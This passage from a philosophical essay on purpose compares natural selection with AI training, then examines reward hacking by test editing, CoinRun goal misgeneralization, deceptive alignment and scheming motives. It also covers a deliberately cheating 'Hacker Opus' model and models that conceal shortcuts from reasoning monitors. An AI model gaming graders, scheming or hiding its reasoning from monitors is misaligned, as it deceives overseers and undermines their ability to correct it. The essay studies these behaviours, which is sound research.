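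He suggests that one could respond to his conclusion by rejecting field theory for missing whatever seems special about the history of life, by looking for that special quality somewhere other than in goal-directedness, or by accepting that goal-directedness is common and starting to measure it. He mostly prefers the last, and admits that on most days he sees evolution as a very complicated version of the ball in the bowl. In that sense, evolution may well have goals, but this gives us little more reason to think life is *for* something than the ball does.

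### Reasons that nobody had

Dennett offers a different kind of purpose without a mind. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, since the chick will get all the food its foster parents bring. The chick doesn't know the reason, and nobody did before people studied cuckoos. Dennett calls such reasons *free-floating rationales*. They explain why a behaviour evolved, though nobody had them in mind at the time.

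The cuckoo's behaviour spread because of its benefit, so the reason for it does more than describe a lucky result. The reason amounts to a selected effect, described as a rational agent would see it. This is a reply to the sceptic who says that a reason nobody has is only a cause. It supports the claim that traits have purposes, but Dennett doesn't extend that claim to evolution as a whole.

Dennett made this clear in a written reply to the journalist Robert Wright, who had interviewed him and thought he had conceded the point. He says that the universe as a whole has no purpose, and that evolution happens simply because it can. But evolution produces processes with what he calls "quasi-purpose", some of which eventually lead to creatures with conscious purposes like ours. An embryo's development is somewhere in between. It has no foresight and doesn't represent its goal, but selection has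 shaped it over a very long time to produce a working animal. Dennett sees no sign that anything has shaped the growth of life on Earth in that way.

### Was evolution set up for something?

In *Evolution and Higher Purpose*, Wright (2016) accepts that natural selection is the only engine of evolution, but suspects that it may serve a larger purpose. He starts from Paley's point that a watch, unlike a stone, needs a special explanation. Dawkins agrees that organisms need one too, and says that natural selection provides it. Wright asks whether the whole of life on Earth might also need a special explanation.

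Wright's main evidence is that the history of life on Earth resembles the development of an animal. A squirrel's egg develops into parts that do different jobs and keep the whole squirrel going, eventually including a brain that governs the rest. Life on Earth has also become more complex over billions of years. Plants release oxygen that animals use, and animals release carbon dioxide that plants use. Humans have now connected themselves through information technology into something like a global brain. We know how a squirrel's egg develops, but we still want to know why there are eggs that develop this way. Wright thinks we should ask the same about the first living things, which he compares to seeds.

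In his reply, Dennett identifies the main weakness in this comparison. Squirrels' eggs develop as they do because earlier eggs developed in a similar way and became squirrels that reproduced. Life on Earth has no such ancestors that we know of. We have also seen many eggs become squirrels, but we have seen life develop on only one planet, so we can't tell whether it would usually become more complex.

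Wright acknowledges that he has only one case and that his arguments aren't overwhelming. He also suggests where the missing ancestors could come from. The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed that universes reproduce and pass on their properties, and Wright thinks a version of this process could have given evolution a purpose without any God. If life had helped earlier universes to reproduce, life in our universe might have a function for the same reason that a heart does. But supporting this idea would require evidence that universes have descendants and that life affects how many they have. *Michael Shermer and Robert Wright on evolution and "purpose"* (2017), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, asks what empirical evidence there is for any purpose beyond ordinary natural processes. The resemblance Wright points to is some evidence, but very weak.

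Wright and Yudkowsky argued about this in a 2010 video conversation, which Wright's site republished in 2023 as *AI, Evolution, and the Singularity*. Yudkowsky objected that living things work against each other too much to be parts of one goal-directed system. His earlier essays had made similar points. *An Alien God* argues that a toaster's designer would not include one part to send electricity to the coils and another to stop it from reaching them, whereas foxes evolve to catch rabbits and rabbits evolve to escape foxes. *Thou Art Godshatter* concludes that evolution is "not a unitary purpose".

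Wright replied that organisms have internal conflicts too, and we still call them purposive. Okasha's fruit fly example confirms this. But organisms have evolved ways to keep most of their genes working together, and nothing comparable keeps foxes and rabbits working together, so their conflict is good evidence that the living world as a whole isn't acting as one agent.

The conflict between foxes and rabbits is weaker evidence about whether something set up evolution for a purpose, because a thing can be made for a purpose without acting purposively. A casino has a purpose for its roulette wheel, but the wheel isn't trying to do anything. Similarly, an engineer might run a simulated evolution to find a good shape for an aerial. The designs would compete, and none of them would be trying to become a good aerial, but the engineer would still have set up the process to produce one. If someone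 had started life on Earth as an experiment, the conflict between foxes and rabbits might even be part of the plan.

The possibility that evolution was designed for a purpose is hard to rule out, but we don't need it to explain how evolution began. If every design required a designer, we would have to ask who designed the first designer. Yudkowsky argues in *The Wonder of Evolution* that natural selection ends this regress because it can work while being stupid and inefficient. Even if evolution had a purpose, it would not have to be survival. Wright thinks it has more to do with increasing organisation. Similarly, an engineer who uses selection to design an aerial only wants the aerial.

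### Is self-perpetuation an empty aim?

Some philosophers object to treating survival as an ultimate purpose, even for organisms. In *Why The Idea Of Purpose Won't Go Away*, Midgley (2011) notes that biologists officially reject teleology. Yet she thinks they treat life as aiming to perpetuate itself when they explain each feature of human life by how it helps people reproduce. She calls this aim "empty because it is circular", since life would go on only so that life could go on. She would rather treat living things as subjects with needs and directions of their own.

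A circular aim isn't always empty. Someone can want to go on living for its own sake, and we can predict a good deal about that person from the desire. Specific claims about what helps organisms reproduce aren't empty either, because they can be false, as when a supposed adaptation proves to be a by-product. Midgley's charge is stronger against the claim that life as a whole aims to continue. If any form of life would fulfill that aim, as long as some life remained, the aim explains almost nothing about why life takes the forms it does.

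We can also ask whether organisms need an ultimate aim at all. Many biologists would say that a warbler flies south to find insects, eats insects to stay alive, and stays alive to reproduce. Saying that reproduction is for spreading the warbler's genes mostly describes reproduction again. If reproduction can be an end without serving a further purpose, perhaps feeding can too. Philosophers influenced by Aristotle, such as Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson, explain the purpose of an activity by its place in the life cycle of a species. On their approach, "to find insects" can be a complete answer to why a warbler flies south, because warblers need insects to live as warblers do.

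A biologist could reply that reproduction is special because selection favours traits that increase it even when they cut short other activities. The male redback gives up all his future meals to father more young, whereas a trait that prolonged feeding but prevented reproduction would disappear. This makes reproduction central to explaining how traits evolved, but it doesn't follow that reproduction is the purpose of everything else an animal does. A warbler that never breeds can still succeed in finding food, and a biologist can recognise that success without counting its descendants.

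### Wanting to live

A person who wants to go on living has survival as a subjective purpose, whatever we conclude about natural selection. This doesn't mean that the person has adopted evolution's purpose, even if selection is the reason people want to live. A company may advertise shoes to make money, but the customers it persuades want the shoes, and most of them don't care about the company's profits. Evolution may not even have a purpose to adopt, since on most accounts natural selection, unlike the company, never wanted anything.

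What people want also differs from what selection favoured. Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that our ancestors' brains planned how to get food and sex without any idea of inclusive fitness. Those plans usually led to descendants, so nobody needed to want descendants specifically. Many people now gladly use contraception to have sex without having children. If they had been pursuing reproductive success, they would see contraception as a way of failing.

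An animal may run from a predator only to get away from it, eat only because it is hungry, and seek shade only because it is hot. The desires behind these actions keep it alive, but it could have all of them without representing its own survival. To show that it wanted to survive, we would need evidence of a more general goal. For example, it might give up a food it liked after learning that the food was slowly killing it, even though the food had never made it feel ill. Few animals other than humans seem likely to understand enough to pass such a test.

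People can understand that natural selection favors survival and reproduction, and still decide against both. A firefighter who dies while rescuing a stranger has given up survival and any chance of further children, but has not failed at anything they were trying to do. Someone who had read about evolution could decide to leave as many descendants as possible. Reproductive success would then be a subjective purpose of theirs, because they had chosen it.

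## Judging trained AI systems

Unlike natural selection, AI systems have developers who can say what they wanted. But the developers' intentions tell us less than we might expect about the finished system. Two networks that did equally well in training may pursue different things, or nothing at all, just as some people want children and others don't, though all of them descend from ancestors who reproduced.

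### How training selects

A language model starts by learning to predict text. It gives a probability to each possible next word, and its *loss* is high when it gives the actual next word a low probability. An algorithm called *gradient descent* then lowers the loss by following its slope and adjusting every number in the network. Flint's square-root program also followed a slope, but it adjusted only one number.

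Developers then commonly use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score called the *reward*, and the algorithm makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's attempts at a coding task take a shortcut, such as editing the test that checks the code. Every shortcut passes, but only half of the other attempts do. If training multiplied the share of each kind of attempt by its success rate, shortcuts would rise to 0.1 / 0.55, or about 18 per cent of attempts. The dark beetles increased by the same amount because they were also twice as successful as their rivals. Real training algorithms use different formulas, but they also tend to make high-reward attempts more common, and they can reinforce a shortcut only if the model sometimes tries it.

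In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the program often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. "Purpose" could refer to four different things here:

| Whose purpose, or what | In CoinRun |
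|---|---|
| The developers' purpose | A program that gets the coin |
| The objective that training rewards | Touching the coin |
| The behaviour that training preserves | Running and jumping to the right |
| The finished system's own goal, if any | The end of the level, or no goal at all |

During training, reaching the coin meant reaching the end of the level, so training didn't favor either one as the goal. Moving the coin separates the two, just as painting a small ball red would separate size from color in Sober's toy. The result is evidence that the coin isn't the program's goal, but it doesn't show that the program represents the end of the level. The program may only have rules for getting past obstacles and moving right.

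### Do parts of a network have selected effects?

Some parts of a trained network seem to be there because of what they do. Suppose a group of weights in the CoinRun network detects pits. If those weights have their present values because detecting pits led to more reward, then detecting pits is their function under Wright's definition. Millikan's main definition doesn't apply, because it requires copying and gradient descent only alters a single network.

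Garson's theory requires only that a thing outlasted its rivals because of what it did (differential retention), not that it was copied. Gradient descent is a problem for this theory too, because the rivals may never have existed. A zebra's striped ancestors lived alongside plainer ones, but the algorithm calculates what a slightly different network would have done without that network ever being built.

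In reinforcement learning, a model may make several attempts at the same task, and these attempts are rivals of a kind. The probabilities of its possible answers add up to 1, so making one answer likelier makes the others less likely. This fixed total is not enough to make probability the shared resource that Garson requires, because the shares of hard and soft rocks on a beach also add up to 1, and the rocks are not competing.

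Derived functions give a simpler answer. A caddis-fly larva's stones get their function from the mechanism that arranged them, and a network's pit detector could get its function from the training algorithm, which people built to produce networks that score well. On this view, a program that runs past the coin has failed at what its training was for, even though it is doing exactly what training preserved.

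Training might also give a network internal states that control its behavior because of what they indicate, which Dretske denied to the thermostat. An engineer connected the thermostat's metal strip to the boiler, but no engineer chose which of the network's numbers would respond to pits. Those numbers came to control the character's jumps because they indicated pits, much as the jay's brain came to control its response to butterflies. This makes the detector a plausible representation of a pit, but it doesn't give the network a goal, because the jay also had to find something rewarding or unpleasant before it could learn from experience.

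The historical evidence, at least, is far better for a trained network than for zebras. Developers can save the network at many points during training and rerun the training with one thing changed. If they took the pits out of the levels and no detector formed, they would have good evidence that pits explain the detector. Other numbers in the network may keep part of their random starting values because changing them made no difference to the score. These are more like a gene variant that spread by drift.

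### The comparison with evolution

Long before today's language models, Yudkowsky used the gap between what natural selection favoured and what people want as a warning about trained systems. He concluded that optimising a system for one thing needn't make it want that thing.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced technical terms for this idea in their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They called the training algorithm the *base optimiser* and the criterion it uses to score networks the *base objective*. Training might produce a *mesa-optimiser*, a network that searches among possible actions for those that best meet some objective. That objective, the *mesa-objective*, could differ from the base objective yet produce the same behaviour in training. They compared evolution to a base optimiser and humans to mesa-optimisers.

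*Risks from Learned Optimization* counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally, which excludes the bottle cap and a program that merely follows rules for running right. The definition allows for a worrying case called *deceptive alignment*. A network whose objective differs from the training objective might understand that it is in training and do well on purpose so that training doesn't change its objective.

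The main objection to the comparison is that evolution and gradient descent work on different things. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that evolution shaped human desires only indirectly. It selected genomes, which set up a brain's learning processes and some of its basic rewards, and each person's desires then developed through experience. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, far too few to specify each of a brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. Gradient descent, however, adjusts a network's connections directly, many thousands of times. On this view, gradient descent is more like a person's learning during a lifetime than like evolution.

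Another difference is that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them want it. A language model has learned about its developers' aims from text before reinforcement learning begins. Developers can also notice an unwanted behaviour and change the training, whereas nobody was monitoring evolution for behaviours like contraception.

These differences make evolution a poor guide to how often trained systems will acquire unintended goals, or how far those goals will differ from the intended ones, but they don't rule out such goals. Training directly adjusted a single network to produce the CoinRun program, which still did something other than what its developers had rewarded. This is better evidence than the history of human desires, though it comes from a much simpler system than a language model.

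### Is reward what the system is after?

Even if we know what training rewarded, the system may not want reward. Alex Turner argued this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward arrives after the network has acted, and it directly changes the numbers that produced the action. The CoinRun program could be trained without receiving the reward as an input, so it needn't represent reward. Turner thinks reward "chisels" habits of thought into a system, and those habits may or may not include thoughts about reward.

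We can see the same distinction in a person who declines an addictive drug because they know that taking it would strengthen their desire to take it again. A process that would reinforce a behaviour need not be attractive beforehand.

Turner's argument rules out a bad inference, but a system could still learn to pursue reward, particularly if it knows how its training works. An experiment from August 2026 comes close to showing this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of the company's model Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them flawed or impossible. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated freely on graded tasks. On tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused, for example, to help with a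 terrorist plot. But it would help with such requests if the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader where the model could see it.

The visible grader changed Hacker Opus's behaviour, as we would expect if the model wanted high grades. But the model might instead have learned to respond to a grader out of habit, as the well-practised rats did to a lever. We could test this by telling it that this grader gives high marks for refusing. A system that wanted high grades would start to refuse, while one with only the habit would probably carry on cheating.

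Bad behaviour spread much further in a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues. They trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave dangerous advice and recommended theft in conversations unrelated to code. The two experiments used different kinds of training, so the contrast has no single explanation. But it shows that we can't predict what else a model will do just from knowing that it learned to do something bad.

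### Motives that training can't separate

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a general way to think about these possibilities in 2025, in Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*. They treat a motive as one kind of *cognitive pattern* in an AI system, and ask what behaviour it would cause and whether that behaviour would lead training to keep the motive. We should expect to find motives that pass this test. Several very different ones do:

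| Motive | Why training might keep it | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what the developers intended | The intended behaviour usually scores well | A task where a shortcut scores higher |
| Getting a high score | It leads to whatever scores well | A task with no score, or an odd scoring rule |
| Gaining influence later | Scoring well in training helps the system to reach deployment with its motive intact | A real chance to gain influence |
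| A mixture of narrower drives | Each drive scores well in some tasks | A new task where the drives conflict |

A system that behaves well in training for the third reason is often called a *schemer*. It would not need to value a high score in itself, just as someone may work hard at a job only to be promoted.

If all four motives lead to the same behaviour, we cannot learn which one is present by watching more of that behaviour. Someone who initially thought the first motive was four times as likely as the second should still think so after a million identical successes. They would have to base their opinion on other grounds, such as which motive is simpler or which the model was more likely to pick up from the text it learned to predict.

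Flaws in the scoring can make the motives behave differently, and even a small flaw can matter a great deal if training continues for long enough. Suppose that one task in 50 has a faulty check that only a shortcut can pass. A system that always did what its developers intended would succeed at most 98 per cent of the time, while one that wanted a high score could succeed every time. If motives spread as simply as beetles' colours do, the odds of score-seeking relative to the intended motive would rise by a factor of 1/0.98 each round, or about 7.5 over 100 rounds.

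The follow-up essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once a system is in use. It also notes that the model leaves out the effect of a system's own reflection, which matters because someone who thinks about their desires may end up rejecting some of them. A reader of the Alignment Forum version of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* pointed out that if systems keep learning while people use them, selection doesn't stop at deployment, so any prediction of a motive has to specify a time.

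Another problem is that the approach begins with motives and predicts which would survive. A list of rules that produced the same behaviour would survive just as well. The model can therefore help us choose among motives for a system that has some, but it can't show that a system has any.

### Unable or unwilling?

When a system does badly at a task, it may lack the ability or it may not be using the ability it has. The measures of how well a goal predicts behaviour don't separate the two, so a clumsy mouse that badly wants cheese gets a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by testing each ability on its own and then seeing whether models used it in a larger task. Their measure is

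goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it makes mistakes.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five simulated blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. For a block of 8.3 centimetres, that error is about 0.8 centimetres, the same as the average gap between the second-tallest and third-tallest of five blocks, so measuring each block once will often lead to the wrong choice. Averaging nine measurements would cut the typical error to under 0.3 centimetres.

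To find out how well a model could measure, Everitt and colleagues asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated thousands of towers built by always choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest, with measurement errors the same size as the model's. Two random blocks have an average combined height of 15 centimetres, and the best two out of five average 17.5. Suppose the simulated towers average 17.2 for a model, but its actual towers average 16.1. The model's towers are 1.1 centimetres taller than random ones, and the simulated towers are 2.2 centimetres taller, so its goal-directedness is 1.1 / 2.2, or 0.5.

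The four main tasks required different combinations of abilities:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Choose two such towers and build them, despite random errors and distracting text |
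| Combined | Do the same without being given the heights |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: three Google Gemini models, three OpenAI GPT models and two Anthropic Claude models. Several reached full goal-directedness, a score of 1, on cognitive effort, but most fell short on other tasks, especially information gathering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1 overall. Even they seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, though the difference was within the margin of error. On the plan-and-execute task, both built imperfect towers but scored very high because they built about as well as they had when building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they had been almost perfect at building on its own but did no better than the other models on this task.

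Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

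It is less clear that this stable property is willingness. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model with such a habit would stop measuring early even if nothing in it resembled a lack of interest. They also measured only how fully models pursued the goal in their instructions, so a model with a strong goal of its own could score close to 0.

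Those eight models are long out of date, and recent figures for newer ones concern cheating. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports cheating rates from Gray Swan, an AI security company, of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Cawley notes that training can teach a model to pass a check without doing the task. Such a model might score low on pursuing the task and high on pursuing the check. A low rate of cheating is welcome whatever explains it, but each of the motives in Mallen and Shlegeris's model could produce one if cheating was seldom rewarded in training or seemed likely to be caught.

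### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a direct way to discover their motives. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which Google's model of that name considers sabotage but decides against it because the model would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Someone who saw only that the model refrained might have assumed it had a better reason.

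Written reasoning is useful in this way only if training does not directly shape it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not used to make any released model. Over its course, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

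Suppose there were 1,000 shortcuts at the start and their number also rose by 26 per cent. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from 112 to 459, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to 801. The much larger fall in hacking terms would mean that the model was also writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent. But "hide" could mean either that the models stopped stating their intent in order to conceal it, or only that it was concealed because they stopped stating it.

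The counterfactual test gives a fairly clear result for the Google run. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The silence was therefore probably caused by the pressure on the reasoning, not by chance or by something that happens in any long training run.

Reasoning that didn't mention a shortcut avoided the penalty, so training made such reasoning more common. This history suggests that if the silence was for anything, it was for avoiding the penalty, which may even be its function in the sense that Garson's theory allows. The size of the change can be explained without a plan. The odds that a shortcut went unmentioned rose by a factor of about 4.5, which 1,000 successive increases of 0.15 per cent would produce.

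However, training would also have favoured a model that knew its reasoning was being checked and set out to deceive the checker. Both kinds of silence avoid the penalty, so we can't distinguish them by the history, the percentages or the model's abilities. thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. This ability doesn't show that it aims to conceal anything.

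What would separate them is a change in circumstances in which a habit of silence and an aim to conceal lead to different behaviour:

| Change, without further training | If silence is only a habit | If the model aims to conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it afterwards how it solved the task | It describes the shortcut | It leaves the shortcut out or lies |
| Tell it that a monitor will now inspect its code instead | It leaves the shortcut in plain sight | It disguises the shortcut |
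| Convince it that nobody minds shortcuts | It stays silent at first | It mentions them again |

The last of these resembles making the rats' food pellets worthless, because researchers remove the reason to conceal and see whether the behaviour changes. It only works if the model believes what it is told. A model that suspects a test may go on concealing, which would make an aim look like a habit. The first can make a habit look like an aim, because a model might deny its shortcuts out of a second habit if earlier training had rewarded confident reports of success. The strongest evidence of an aim would be that, as researchers blocked the old ways of concealing, the model kept finding new ones, including some that training had never rewarded. This would show both recovery and plasticity, and "it is trying not to get caught" would then predict the model's behaviour better than any short list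 of habits.

Researchers could also look inside the network for a state that represents being caught. As the grid-world probes showed, finding such information doesn't prove that the network uses it, so they would have to alter the state without changing the rest of the task. If the model kept taking shortcuts but began to mention them in its code comments and answers to questions as well as its reasoning, it would be hard to describe its earlier failure to mention them as a habit of leaving out certain words.
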